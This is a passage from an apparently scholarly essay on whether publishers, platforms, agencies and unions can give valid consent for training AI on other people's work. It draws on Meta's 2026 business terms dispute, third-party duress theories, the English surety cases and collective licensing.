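In October 2026 Meta proposed terms for business accounts that combined all three kinds of bundling. Nieman Lab, a Harvard publication about journalism, covered them on 15 October, two weeks before they were due to take effect. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Removes Commercial Terms Language Experts Said Allowed Scraping of News Sites* (2026) reproduces the wording. Businesses would authorise Meta to use scrapers, bots and "test credentials" to collect content from web pages associated with their products or services. Meta could then use any of that content to "provide, develop, improve, research, train, and maintain the integrity of" its products. Its general terms of service list "AI at Meta" among those products.

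The terms applied to businesses that managed pages, bought advertisements, sent marketing messages or used Meta's dashboard, a group that includes virtually every news organisation. Businesses could not opt out, and Meta told those that disagreed to stop using its products commercially. Meta made the permission a condition of using an account commercially, combined training with other uses, and added verbs such as "develop" and "improve" that could cover almost anything.

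Three legal experts reviewed the terms for Nieman Lab. James Grimmelmann read them as clear permission to train on anything on a publisher's site, and thought the test credentials would technically let Meta sign up as a fake user to get behind a registration wall. Benjamin Sobel, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, compared the arrangement to tying, which in competition law means selling one product only to customers who also take another. The media lawyer Matt Topic was unsure whether a court would enforce the clause but advised publishers to assume it would.

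Meta replied that it was only gathering crawling language from several sets of terms into one place, and that its crawlers would behave as before. According to The Free Speech Center's *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026), its spokesman Andy Stone said the company wanted accurate information about products for sale on other websites. Meta's claim that it was only gathering existing terms was partly right. *Meta's New Terms Expand Crawling Rights Beyond Advertisers* (Southern, 2026) reports that advertisers had already granted such rights, but the new terms had other business users grant them too. A newspaper that only ran a Facebook page would therefore have been giving Meta new rights.

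The result of the separability test differs between parts of the clause. A shoe shop that advertises its catalogue on Instagram wants the prices to be right, so letting Meta check them on the shop's website is part of the service, but training a general-purpose model on that website is not. A newspaper that uses Facebook to post links needs neither the checking nor the training, but if it had refused, it would have lost all its business accounts and the audience it had built there.

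On 16 October, the day after Nieman Lab's report, Meta removed the word "train" from its terms and limited the permitted uses to "advertising and business products". Experts told Nieman Lab that the revised terms still allowed broad scraping and might override robots.txt (Heer, 2026, *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again*). Meta maintained that website owners could still use the file to signal their preferences.

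The narrower list of products was a real concession, but deleting "train" achieved less than it seemed to. Meta offers generative AI tools for making advertisements, and companies normally improve such tools by training them. If "develop" and "improve" still applied to those tools, the revised terms arguably still permitted training, and a business reading them would have been less likely to realise it.

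On 23 October Meta also postponed the start of the terms from 30 October to 20 November. The UK's competition regulator, the CMA (2026), says this followed its talks with the company. On 28 October Meta promised to consult industry groups first and to wait longer if necessary.

The Oslo District Court suspended the terms the same day, until it could fully assess whether they were legal. The Free Speech Center reports that 180 media companies were behind the case, while Gama (2026), in *Justiça proíbe Meta de usar conteúdo jornalístico sem autorização*, reports ten media groups. Both figures may be right, since one group can own many publications. According to the chair of MBL, the Norwegian media association that supported the case, the court agreed that Meta was dominant and that the terms were unreasonable. MBL wanted Meta to use journalism in AI products only under "a separate, voluntary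 agreement" with payment, and not to marginalise publishers that refused the new terms. The publishers' consent would be far more convincing if the agreement were separate and they were free to refuse it. They can reasonably bargain for payment, but consent can be valid without it.

Judge Guilherme Madeira Dezem granted three Brazilian associations of newspapers, magazines and broadcasters an injunction against Meta in São Paulo on 3 November. Pires (2026), in *Liminar impede Meta de coletar dados de sites jornalísticos para treinamento*, describes the suspended clause as part of a standard-form contract that let users keep an account only if they permitted data collection. The judge also ordered Meta to keep the outlets' accounts fully working if the outlets refused permission, and set a fine of one million reais (about €162,000) a day, up to 100 million reais.

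Jornal Económico's *Justiça brasileira proíbe Meta de utilizar conteúdos da imprensa para treinar IA* (2026) reports that the judge found it a manifest abuse of right to require outlets to give away their work in order to stay connected to the channels where the public gets its news. On this reasoning, as in Dougherty's blackmail case, Meta may set conditions for its accounts, but not this one. The judge ruled without hearing Meta because the harm would be irreversible once it had trained its models on the content. That was a good reason to act quickly, but a ruling made without Meta's side is weak evidence of how a full trial would end. The Norwegian order was provisional too.

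The CMA opened its investigation on 30 October. It will assess whether Meta is dominant in a British market and, if so, whether it abused that position by imposing unfair terms. The CMA was concerned that businesses would have no choice about whether or how Meta used their content. Meta welcomed "the opportunity to explain our approach" (Stanciuc, 2026, *CMA opens Meta investigation over use of publishers’ content for AI*). The CMA has made no finding and expects to gather initial evidence until January 2027. In the United States, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive asking him to withdraw the terms.

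On 5 November Meta took down the preview of the terms. Tameez (2026), in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*, quotes Meta's notice that the changes "are now paused and will not take effect on November 20, 2026." Meta gave no new date and said that its existing terms remained in effect.

The Association of American Publishers argued that Meta, by asking for permission, had implicitly admitted needing it. If so, Meta had conceded P1, the premise that using the data without consent would wrong someone. But people often ask for permission they think they don't need, to avoid a dispute. Heer (2026), in *Meta’s New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training*, suspects that Meta wanted protection in case American courts reject its fair use arguments. That would explain the clause without treating it as an admission. The publishers' other complaint, that Meta was compelling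 consent, is stronger because it holds whether or not Meta needed to ask.

Southern (2026), in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*, reported on 10 November that the advertising terms still in force after the pause let Meta crawl advertisers' websites, including for training. The CMA is investigating the existing terms as well as the proposed changes, according to its *Suspected abuse of a dominant position in relation to Meta’s commercial terms* (2026).

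A newspaper that has bought Facebook advertisements to sell subscriptions may therefore already have given Meta the permission that publishers fought in October. Meta could point out that these advertisers accepted the terms and did not object while they were in force. But many publishers objected within days once Nieman Lab explained what similar wording meant, which suggests that the advertisers had not known about the clause. The person who clicked "accept" was probably a marketing employee buying advertisements, who may never have thought about the newspaper's articles or their writers.

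## When someone else gives or extracts the consent

A newspaper's marketing employee who accepts Meta's advertising terms may be permitting Meta to train on the work of every journalist there, though none of the journalists accepted the terms. Developers get much of their material this way, through an intermediary that grants or collects permission for other people's data. The intermediary can be a publisher, platform, agency, employer or union.

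Intermediaries weaken the argument from consent at different points. If a publisher licenses its whole catalogue without asking its authors, it is doubtful that the authors consented (P2). If a publisher tells its authors to sign or lose their next book, those who sign do consent, so P2 is true, but their consent may be invalid. Ordinary users can also act as intermediaries, and then it is doubtful that the use infringes nobody else's claims (P5).

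### Signing for other people

Authority to consent for other people has limits. A neighbour given a key to water the plants may let themselves in, but not a film crew.

Publishers can usually point to a contract. Trade authors license particular rights in a book, while academic authors often sign over the whole copyright in an article to get it published. A publisher that owns the copyright can generally license the article to a developer without asking the author. It can also make a reasonable moral argument that an author who sells a copyright takes the risk of uses nobody foresaw, just as someone who sells a field can't complain when the buyer finds oil under it.

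That argument fits a writer who sold the copyright for a fee better than it fits academics, who normally receive nothing for an article. Academics give up the copyright because they want people to read and cite their work, and a chatbot can pass on their findings without naming them. An academic who signed a form in 2005 would have expected the publisher to print the article and sell access to it through libraries. Whether the signature also covers training depends on what the author could reasonably have taken the form to mean, as it does for users who accepted "improve our services".

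Platforms rely on a clause in their terms of service to pass users' posts to other companies, though many users never learn of it. Developers that buy data from platforms and publishers can ask for a warranty, a promise that the seller holds the rights it is selling. If the promise is false, the developer may be able to recover money, but it still lacks the consent of the people the seller never asked.

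### Data about other people

About 270,000 people installed a personality quiz on Facebook in the mid-2010s, and Facebook let the app collect data about their friends too. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data from the app. Facebook estimated in 2018 that the app might have gathered data on up to 87 million people, more than 300 for every person who installed it. Even if everyone who installed the quiz had read and understood the terms, they could not have consented for their friends.

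Private conversations with chatbots have the same problem. Someone who asks for advice after a quarrel with their sister has to describe her, and usually does her no wrong by doing so. But they have no right to let a company train on what she said in confidence.

European law divides the responsibility in a similar way. The GDPR exempts people who handle others' data for purely personal purposes, which normally includes the user who types in the sister's story, but it applies to the company. The user's consent is not a legal basis for processing the sister's data, so the company needs another one, usually legitimate interests.

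Conversations between several people are harder to separate by who consented. Suppose Ana lets a messaging company train on her messages and Ben refuses. The company could use only Ana's half, but if she has written "I'm so sorry about your diagnosis", her half reveals something private about Ben. The safest rule is to leave out any conversation in which someone has refused. In a group of 20 people, one refusal would then exclude the messages of 19 people who were happy to contribute. That seems excessive for a group that swaps recipes, but right for a support group.

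Not every mention of another person infringes a claim. The sister has no complaint if the company learns that she owns a red car. For more sensitive facts, a developer can remove names and identifying details before training, or leave out conversations about health. These steps may help justify the use, but the developer should not describe the sister's data as "consented".

### The puzzle of third-party duress

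Suppose a publisher has contracted to publish each of its authors' next books. A developer offers to pay the publisher for every title whose author signs a form permitting AI training. The publisher tells the authors that it will break its contract with anyone who does not sign. One author can't afford to sue, and signs. The developer has not threatened anyone. Does the developer have the author's valid consent?

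This is third-party duress, because the publisher applies the pressure and the developer receives the consent. Coercion by a third party can make consent invalid, as a case in *Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements* illustrates. An assailant threatens to kill you unless you "donate" a kidney to his sister. You have no better options than a cancer patient who must choose between harsh treatment and death, but your options are bad because someone is coercing you. The case counts against treating the author's lack of choice as simply a fact about their life, for which the developer isn't responsible. Some bioethicists have taken that view of patients whose families press them into treatment, comparing the pressure to the pain that drives a patient with appendicitis to accept surgery.

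Dougherty argues that duress doesn't always invalidate consent when it comes from someone other than the person receiving the consent. In a case called Crockery Dilemma, Bully will smash Victim's vase unless Bystander smashes Victim's teapot. Bystander can't stop Bully, and Victim, who would rather lose the teapot, asks Bystander to smash it. Bystander doesn't wrong Victim by doing so, which means that Victim's consent was valid.

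In Third-Party Acquiescence, Bully will smash Victim's glasses unless Victim asks Stranger for a pinch. Stranger knows that the request alone will save the glasses. If Victim asks and Stranger goes ahead with the pinch, Stranger wrongs Victim.

Bystander and Stranger are equally innocent of the threat, but smashing the teapot saves the vase, while the pinch saves nothing. The publisher's authors are in Victim's position in Third-Party Acquiescence, because the signature is what protects them. Once the developer has the form, it could leave an author's book out of its training data and the author would still keep the contract. The case would be closer to Crockery Dilemma if the publisher punished authors whose books the developer did not use.

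### Does the developer have the author's consent?

Philosophers have proposed several solutions to the puzzle, and they disagree most about developers that know nothing of the threat.

Millum argues in *Consent Under Pressure* (2013) that illegitimate third-party threats always invalidate consent if they are strong enough to control the decision. Valid consent requires that the person with the authority to decide makes the decision, and here the coercer makes it. A weaker threat leaves consent intact. Millum's example is a 16-year-old who joins a study because his mother will be cross if he doesn't. An editor's hint of disappointment would therefore not invalidate an author's consent, but a threat to cancel the book that pays their rent probably would.

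Millum argues, however, that the recipient may act on invalid consent if doing so would be a "reasonable joint decision", one that the two people would reach if each took the other's viewpoint as seriously as their own. In one example, a coercer will beat Victim unless she sells her bicycle for $100. The buyer needs a bicycle to get to work and can't afford to give the money away, so buying it is the best that the two of them can do together. Training on a book would rarely meet this test, because one title makes hardly any difference to a large model and the author would much prefer the developer to leave it out. On Millum's view, a developer that knows the author consented under threat should leave the book out.

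According to Millum, a recipient who has no reason to suspect coercion does nothing wrong by accepting the consent, but may have to put things right later. If Victim hands someone $500 under a threat and asks for it back after escaping, the recipient should return it. A developer that learns of the threat after training can't return the book in this way, but it can delete its copy and leave the book out of the next model.

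Dougherty accounts for the teapot case by adding an exception to the Complaint Principle, called the Authorization Principle. Consent is valid despite third-party duress if the person sincerely authorises the recipient to act on their behalf, in circumstances that the recipient can't control. The test of sincerity is what the person would choose if they could direct the recipient's behaviour. Victim would direct Bystander to smash the teapot, but wouldn't direct Stranger to go through with the pinch. The exception doesn't cover someone who makes the threat themselves, because the victim would direct them to withdraw it.

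The author who signs the form would tell the developer to file it and not train on the book, so the developer doesn't have valid consent, whether or not it knows of the threat. If the publisher punished authors whose books went unused, an author might sincerely ask the developer to train. But the developer would then have to show that the circumstances were beyond its control, which is hard when it could refuse to buy from a publisher that threatens people.

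Bajaj and Tomlin (2023), in *Consenting Under Coercion*, object that people can consent to something without wanting it. If Joan asks to come in and Andrew replies "If you must", she may enter, though he clearly wishes she wouldn't. Bajaj and Tomlin ask why consent should require a sincere wish when a third party makes threats. Dougherty could answer that a coerced "yes" needs support that Andrew's doesn't, because nobody has threatened Andrew.

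Gerver (2021), in *Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, argues that consent is valid if the person's options include everything that the recipient has a duty to offer, and no "autonomy-reducing options" that the recipient has a duty not to offer. The developer can protect the author with almost no loss to itself by accepting the form and not using the book, so it plausibly has a duty to offer that option. If it trains on the book without offering it, the consent is invalid.

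Bajaj and Tomlin point out an awkward consequence of Gerver's condition. Suppose the developer tells the author, "Sign, and we won't train on your book." The developer has offered everything it should, so the condition seems to make the author's consent to training valid, but only as long as nobody trains. Such consent permits nothing, like permission to borrow a car on Tuesday provided that you don't borrow it on Tuesday. Gerver denies that the consent would be valid, but Bajaj and Tomlin doubt that the theory supports the denial.

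Kiener (2021), in *Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion*, distinguishes consent "obtained by" coercion, which is invalid, from consent "merely motivated by" it, which is valid. The recipient obtains consent by coercion in any of these ways:

- by making the threat or helping someone else to make it
- by exploiting it to get something that even the coercer did not demand, as when a tattooist charges five times the usual price to a customer whom someone will beat up unless they get a tattoo
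- by helping it succeed, which means denying the victim a way out that would cost the recipient and others little.

In a case called Neglect, an uncle coerces someone into offering a kidney to a cousin. The surgeon should have noticed the coercion but doesn't, and operates. The surgeon could instead have spoken to the donor alone and issued a confidential statement that the donor was unsuitable. Kiener counts the consent as invalid even though the surgeon didn't know about the coercion. By the same reasoning, the developer's permission is invalid if the developer knew or should have known about the publisher's threat. It would also be invalid if the developer used the authors' fear to get extra rights from them, such as permission to imitate their style.

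Kiener rejects Millum's solution because the recipient's interests can't explain why the victim has no complaint. Kiener also thinks a "reasonable joint decision" does everything valid consent does, so we may as well call it valid consent. That seems right in the teapot case. Victim asked for what Bystander did, and it would be strange to demand an apology from Bystander afterwards.

Enoch thinks accounts like Kiener's get the cases right without explaining why the same consent can be valid towards one person and invalid towards another. Enoch's explanation is that people always consent to one thing rather than another. The author consented to training rather than losing the contract, but never to training rather than refusing and keeping the contract. Which comparison matters depends on what the author is entitled to from the party relying on the consent.

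The publisher can't rely on the author's signature, because the author is entitled to have it keep its promise. If the author hires a lawyer to fight the publisher, their consent to the fee is valid even though the threat caused it, because the lawyer owes them no protection from the threat beyond the paid work. A developer that doesn't know of the threat is in a similar position, and on Enoch's account the author's consent to it is valid. If the developer does know, the author is entitled to have it protect them, which it can easily do, and its permission fails. The permission also fails if the developer is "in cahoots" with the publisher.

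Bajaj and Tomlin extend Dougherty's scalar approach to third-party duress. They argue that consent under severe coercion is at most partially valid, so the recipient needs an independent and compelling reason to go ahead. Saving the victim from serious harm is such a reason, and so is respecting the victim's request to lose the teapot rather than the vase. On their view, the developer may not train on the author's book, because making a better product is not such a reason.

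Bajaj and Tomlin accept that even a recipient who acts permissibly wrongs the victim. This fits serious cases, in which calling the act "fully consensual" would be an insult. It fits the teapot case less well, and it leaves victims without the power to tell a helper, "You did me no wrong." Bajaj and Tomlin reply that, on their view, victims have a different power, to permit an act while still holding that it wrongs them.

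All these accounts imply that a developer does not have fully valid consent if it knows about the threat and could easily leave the book out. They disagree about a developer that doesn't know about the threat. Dougherty's principles make the consent it receives invalid, Enoch's account makes it valid, and for Kiener the answer depends on whether the developer should have known. Kiener's test suits commercial deals best, because the developer gave the publisher a reason to press the authors by offering money for every form, and it can ask how the publisher collected them.

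Under Dougherty's Subjective Principle, an author's consent can also be invalid because they fear an illegitimate penalty that nobody has threatened. A developer that looks only for explicit threats will miss the pressure on an author who signs because they suspect the publisher drops difficult authors.

### What English banks must do

English courts have faced the same problem in disputes about family homes. A husband's business needs a loan, the bank wants security, and the wife agrees to stand surety, promising to cover the debt if he can't pay. If the husband misled or pressured her, she has a complaint against him. The courts had to decide when that complaint also defeats the bank's claim, even though the bank did not mislead or pressure her.

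In *Barclays Bank v O'Brien* (1993), a husband told his wife that the charge on their home covered only £60,000 and would last three weeks, but it covered all his company's debts to the bank. She signed without reading it, and nobody at the bank explained it to her. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, let her set the charge aside, even though Barclays had not deceived her. A wife gains little from guaranteeing her husband's business debts, and there is a real risk that he has misled or pressured her, so a bank that sees such an arrangement must take reasonable steps to check that she has agreed properly.

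*Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001) set out the steps a bank must take. A bank is "put on inquiry" whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts, even if it has no evidence of pressure. The same applies to other sureties whose relationship with the borrower is not commercial, but not normally to a loan that a couple take out for their joint purposes. The bank must write to the wife directly and tell her that it will need written confirmation from a solicitor who acts for her. It must give the solicitor the financial details and disclose any reason it has to suspect pressure. The solicitor must meet her face to face without her husband, explain the documents and the risk, and make clear that she can refuse.

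The rule does not apply to publishers and authors, because their relationship is commercial, but it is a good model for developers. A bank can't look into a marriage, and a developer can't look into every publisher's dealings with its authors. The courts therefore decided that certain arrangements are risky enough to require precautions, whether or not anything has gone wrong. For AI training, the equivalent would be a deal in which an intermediary earns money from other people's permission and has power over those people. A developer in that position could:

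- write to contributors itself, instead of leaving the publisher to ask them
- tell them what it will pay, what share they will get, how it will use the work, and that it may be unable to remove the work later
- pay for advice from someone independent of the publisher, such as an authors' society, without the publisher present
- let them refuse without the publisher finding out.

Confidential refusal matters most for duress. Advice helps people who have misunderstood the deal, but an author who understands it may still be afraid of losing a contract. The surgeon in Neglect could have ended the uncle's pressure by declaring the donor unsuitable. Similarly, Millum suggests that researchers who suspect a husband has ordered his wife into a study could say that she doesn't meet the entry criteria, or give her the plaster she would have worn after a blood test. A developer wouldn't need to pretend,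 because it will probably reject some titles for their quality or format anyway. If it never gives reasons, the publisher can't tell which authors refused.

*Etridge* also shows how such precautions can become a formality. The solicitor can't stop a wife who insists on signing, and the bank can normally rely on the certificate even if the advice was poor. A developer could treat certificates the same way. Collecting them would improve its legal position but would not make an author's consent morally valid if the developer knew the author was still afraid. Individual advice would also be expensive next to a payment of a few thousand dollars, though one adviser could act for many authors with the same contract.

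### Intermediary capture

Intermediary capture happens when an intermediary controls permission on behalf of other people and uses it for interests that diverge from theirs. It doesn't require threats. A poor bargain doesn't prove capture, because an honest agent can negotiate badly. Better evidence is who received the money, who could refuse, and whether the intermediary asked the people it represents.

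Academic publishing offers a nearly clear-cut example of one party consenting for another. In 2024 Informa, which owns the publisher Taylor & Francis, announced that Microsoft would pay an initial fee of more than $10 million for access to its academic content. Including a further deal, Informa expected more than $75 million from AI partnerships that year. Wiley, another large publisher, reported $23 million from one deal and expected $21 million from a second. According to press reports, some Taylor & Francis authors learned of the Microsoft deal from the news, and Wiley confirmed that its authors could not opt out. Both companies said they would pay royalties where authors' contracts provided for them.

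The publishers can reply that they held the necessary rights, that a developer might otherwise have used the work without paying, and that asking every author would be slow. But Cambridge University Press asked its authors to opt in, so a publisher that says it can't do the same has to explain why. Scholars' original signatures are also weak evidence that they would welcome the sale, because their careers depend on publishing and most have little power to change a publisher's standard form.

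In November 2024, by contrast, HarperCollins let authors of selected older titles choose whether to join a three-year licence with an AI company, which press reports identified as Microsoft. The fee was $5,000 a title, split equally between author and publisher. The terms limited how much of a book the AI company's products could reproduce. The writer Daniel Kibblesmith publicly declined.

The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, welcomed the choice but thought the publisher's half of the fee was too large. Each book stayed out unless its author agreed, so HarperCollins did not control the permission and this was not intermediary capture. A cautious author might still have worried that refusing would annoy the company that would decide on their next book, and a direct letter from the developer would have helped with that.

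Platforms give their contributors less say. Press reports in February 2024 put Reddit's licence to Google at about $60 million a year. In its filing to go public, Reddit valued its data licensing contracts at $203 million in total, over terms of two to three years. The users who wrote the posts received no share of this money. Reddit invited some users and moderators to buy shares at the offer price, but this did not pay them for their writing. Users could delete their posts, but Reddit gave them no setting to keep public posts on the site while excluding them from the licences.

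Deleting doesn't always work either. After the programming forum Stack Overflow announced a deal with OpenAI in May 2024, some users removed or defaced their answers in protest. The site restored the answers and suspended some of the accounts. It had a fair point, because other programmers relied on those answers and the users had published them under a licence that lets anyone reuse them if they give credit. But many of those users doubted that a chatbot would give credit.

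Volunteer moderators, who run Reddit's communities without pay, have tried to resist together. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) describes how moderators made more than 8,000 communities private in protest at the company's data relationships with AI companies. The immediate cause of the 2023 protest was the price Reddit planned to charge for access to its data, which threatened independent apps that many moderators used. Reddit's chief executive defended charging partly because large companies were taking the data for free. The company warned moderators who kept their communities closed that it could replace them, and most reopened. The moderators were also intermediaries, because closing a community silenced all its members, including those who did not care about the dispute.

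Ajmani and colleagues call people like these "secondary stakeholders", who influence AI systems but have no direct contract with them. They interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers, and one type they describe is the "reluctant data contributor". Because they recruited through research groups, advocacy lists and moderator forums, the interviews show what frustrates engaged people but not how common that frustration is.

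### How an intermediary can remove pressure

Ajmani and colleagues also argue that meaningful participation takes more than consent. People need enough information to decide, then a real chance to agree or refuse, and then some power to shape the result. An individual contributor rarely gets that power. A publisher with 200 authors can threaten to drop any one who refuses, because it can do without one. If all 200 refuse together, the threat stops working because the publisher would have nothing to publish. An organisation that can coordinate them protects their freedom to refuse better than a clearer consent form does.

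Performers' unions have the longest experience of this. SAG-AFTRA struck for 118 days in 2023, partly over AI. The film and television agreement that ended the strike requires producers to get a performer's consent before making and using a digital replica, and to give a reasonably specific description of the intended use. Producers must also generally give 48 hours' notice before a scan. The union's 2025 video game agreement goes further and lets performers suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike, so an employer can't use consent given earlier to get around the strike. An individual performer could hardly have won that term.

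Majorities can also approve terms that some members oppose. About 78 percent of voters approved the 2023 agreement, with turnout of about 38 percent, and some opponents thought its AI protections were too weak. When SAG-AFTRA announced its agreement with the voice company Replica Studios in January 2024, it said that affected members had approved the deal. Several well-known voice actors replied that nobody had asked them.

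Such disputes do less damage when the union negotiates the conditions and leaves the decision to each performer. A member who dislikes the Replica agreement can decline to license their voice, and those who accept get terms they could not have secured alone. The vote binds everyone to minimum standards, but it doesn't authorize a replica of anyone's voice. If a union instead agreed that a studio could train on all its members' past performances, the members who voted against would be in much the same position as Wiley's authors, except that they would have had a vote.

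This problem is more serious with collective licensing. A collecting society licenses many people's work at once and shares out the fees, which helps writers whose books are worth too little to negotiate over separately. In 2025 Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency announced that it was developing such a licence for AI training. Some countries allow "extended" licences, which also cover people who never joined the society. The EU's 2019 copyright directive permits extended licences if the society is representative, treats non-members equally, publicises the licence and lets people exclude their work easily.

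The licence can rest on the consent of members who joined knowing what the society does, but for non-members it rests only on silence. Governments may still have good reasons for extended licences, which bring payment to people whom developers might otherwise ignore. In November 2024 Spain's culture ministry proposed one for AI training, with a right to opt out. Many writers, translators and illustrators objected that it would let others license work they wanted to withhold, and the ministry withdrew the proposal in January 2025.

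## Which conditions make consent to AI training meaningful

An extended licence can be lawful even though some of the writers it covers never agreed to it. Similarly, an individual agreement can meet one standard for consent and fail another, because research ethics, privacy law and contract law have different standards. The table uses the US Common Rule, the GDPR and mainly American contract law as examples.

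| | Research ethics | Privacy law | Contract law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of refusal | No penalty, and no loss of benefits the person is otherwise entitled to | No detriment, which can include losing a service the person had no right to | Any cost, unless it comes from a wrongful threat that leaves no reasonable alternative |
| Time to decide | Enough to discuss and consider taking part | Enough to make an informed choice | A reasonable opportunity to review the terms |
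| Separability | A trial with a prospect of medical benefit cannot require permission for unrelated research | A separate choice for each purpose | One acceptance covers the whole agreement |
| Scope | The study described, or the types of later research a reasonable person would expect | The specific purposes stated | Whatever the wording covers, which may include unforeseen uses |
| Who consents | The person, or a legally authorised representative | The person, or a parent for a young child online | Anyone with authority to sign |
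| Withdrawal | At any time, without penalty | At any time, as easily as agreeing | Only if the contract or the law allows it |
| Proof | Normally a signed form | Records showing that the person agreed, and agreed freely | Notice and an outward sign of agreement; anyone who pleads duress must prove it |

### What each standard protects

All three standards give people some time to decide without setting a number of days, so they hardly differ on that row. They differ on the other rows because they protect different things.

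Because a trial can injure participants, research ethics requires that they be able to leave at any moment, whatever the consequences for the sponsor. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), participants normally have a chance to read a consent form that a review board has approved, then sign it and receive a copy. Only a legally authorised representative can consent for them, such as a relative whom the law allows to decide for an unconscious patient. A business agent doesn't qualify, however broad its contract.

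People need control over information about them for as long as an organisation uses it, and privacy law protects that control. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020), an organisation must therefore be able to prove consent for as long as it processes the data. It has to show what the person saw and when they agreed, and showing that its website was set up correctly is not enough.

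The guidelines also explain which losses count as detriment. If a newsletter subscriber withdraws consent to profiling, the retailer may send general discounts instead of personal ones, because it no longer has the data to tailor them. But if a lifestyle app works less well after a user withdraws consent to collecting movement data the app didn't need, the user has suffered a detriment. This means the consent was never valid, and the company must delete the movement data it collected.

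Contract law protects people who rely on bargains. A publisher that has paid for a drawing and printed 20,000 copies could not plan its business if the artist could withdraw permission the next day. This is why courts let agents sign for their clients and hold people to terms they didn't read.

Reliance also explains why contract law treats an agreement as a package. If a court removed a training clause and enforced the rest, the company might have to provide its service on terms it never offered. Indian privacy law allows that outcome. Darapaneni and colleagues explain that when a consent covers more than the stated purpose needs, only the excess is void.

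### An illustrator's three agreements

An invented case shows how far the standards can differ. Mara, an illustrator, keeps 600 drawings on a portfolio site where art directors find her. On 1 March the site emails its users that it will train an image generator on their portfolios from 31 March unless they switch off a setting. Mara is finishing a children's book and doesn't open the email. She uploads two sketches on 5 April. On 20 April she finds the setting and switches it off, but the site has already trained on her drawings.

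Mara's annual subscription to a site that hosts her work ends in September. A plain notice on the renewal page says that the site now trains AI on every customer's work, and that those who object can download their files and leave. Mara objects, but she renews because most of her commissions come through the site.

In October her agency tells her that it has licensed her portfolio to another developer, under a 2019 contract that lets it license her work "in all media". She signs a form confirming the licence after the agency says it will hold back €2,000 in fees it owes her until she does.

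The Common Rule would probably not cover Mara's public drawings, and the GDPR would cover them only as far as they relate to her as an identifiable person. The verdicts below nevertheless apply each standard as if it covered the whole portfolio.

Under research ethics standards, Mara did not consent to the April training. A review board would have had no good reason to waive consent, since the site could easily have asked her on the page where she uploads her work. She did not consent under the GDPR either, because silence isn't agreement, though the site might have relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis instead.

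The site's best argument is in contract law. Mara used the site after the deadline, and an American court might treat that as acceptance if it thought the email gave reasonable notice. She wasn't under duress, because she could have refused and kept her account without penalty. But she never consented, because she didn't know there was anything to decide.

She clearly did consent in September, and a court would very probably hold her to it. Under the GDPR, however, her consent isn't valid, because the site offered no version without training. It made the service depend on consent it didn't need, since a site can host drawings without training on them.

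The site also fell short of research ethics standards for broad consent, because its notice did not describe what the site might build, how long it would keep the drawings or who else might use them. The pressure on Mara did not violate those standards, because her paid year was over and refusing would not have made her lose any benefit she was entitled to.

Under Dougherty's Complaint Principle, Mara's September consent is valid. She agreed only because she would otherwise have lost her account, but the site had promised her nothing beyond the paid year and let her take her files. If it had imposed the clause in May, it would have been threatening to take away months she had already paid for, and her consent would have been invalid. Mara could forgive the site for training without asking in April, but she doesn't do so just by renewing her subscription, even if her September consent is valid.

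The agency's licence does not count as consent in research ethics, because an agent is not a legally authorised representative. It does not give the developer consent under the GDPR either. The EDPB's guidelines require a request for consent to name every organisation that will rely on it, and Mara's 2019 contract did not name this developer. Under contract law, the result depends on the words "in all media". An American court might read them as covering AI training, but a French court probably would not.

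A court could set aside the October form for economic duress, but it might also decide that Mara could reasonably have sued for €2,000 instead of signing. The developer is at even less risk, since American courts generally protect a party that paid in good faith and had no reason to know about a threat.

The form is much easier to judge philosophically. Mara has a right to her fees, so she can legitimately complain that the agency made them depend on her signature. Signing gets her the money whether or not the developer trains on her drawings, so she isn't sincerely authorising the training. Her consent is therefore invalid on Dougherty's account and at most partially valid on Bajaj and Tomlin's. The developer may have a legally enforceable licence without having Mara's valid consent.

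### Conditions for every purpose, and for particular ones

Some conditions hold under all three standards and under the philosophical account:

- The person, or someone acting for them, does something that a reasonable observer would recognise as agreeing.
- They first have a fair chance to find out what they are agreeing to.
- The developer does not get the agreement through a threat that it had no right to make.
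- Anyone who agrees for someone else has the authority to do so.
- The developer uses the material only in ways that the agreement covers.

This is a low standard, and a link to long terms may be enough to meet it in court. Whether a developer needs to do more depends on what it wants the consent for.

If a developer wants to use consent to show that training doesn't wrong people, those people must understand that they are permitting training. They must also be free from illegitimate threats by anyone. Mara was under such a threat in October. The developer doesn't need a signed form, and it may sometimes make a service conditional on permission, as Mara's site did in September.

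If consent is meant to give people control over their information, as in European law, the developer needs to ask about each purpose separately and let people withdraw as easily as they agreed. It also has to keep records of consent and normally still provide the service to people who refuse.

A developer that wants to report people's willingness to contribute should ask them a separate question with no answer preselected, and nobody should lose the service by refusing. Mara's renewal falls far short of these conditions, although her consent was valid.

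A developer that wants a right it can rely on for years has good reason to limit withdrawal of consent, because it will spend money based on the agreement. Material as personal as a voice is an exception. A developer that does limit withdrawal should state the limit prominently.

### Can anyone consent to training?

Pistilli and Trevelin doubt that conditions like these are enough. They describe a "consent gap", in which people can agree to the first use of their data but not to everything a generative model might later do with it. They give three reasons for the gap, which they call the scope problem, the temporality problem and the autonomy trap.

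The scope problem is the argument that nobody can give informed consent to training a generative model. Informed consent, on this view, requires people to foresee how others will use what they give, and nobody can foresee all of a model's outputs. Pistilli and Trevelin add that companies can infer things people never disclosed. The retailer Target, for example, used purchases such as unscented products and vitamins to work out which customers were pregnant.

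The first premise is too strong, because people can consent to uses they cannot foresee. Someone who sells a typeface cannot foresee every poster that will use it, and some posters may be vile, but the sale is still consensual. People can knowingly accept uncertainty if the other party tells them about it, as researchers must when they seek broad consent. Consent to training is also not consent to every output. If Mara lets a company train on her drawings and somebody uses the model to forge a political cartoon in her name, the forgery wrongs her as much as it would have if she had not consented.

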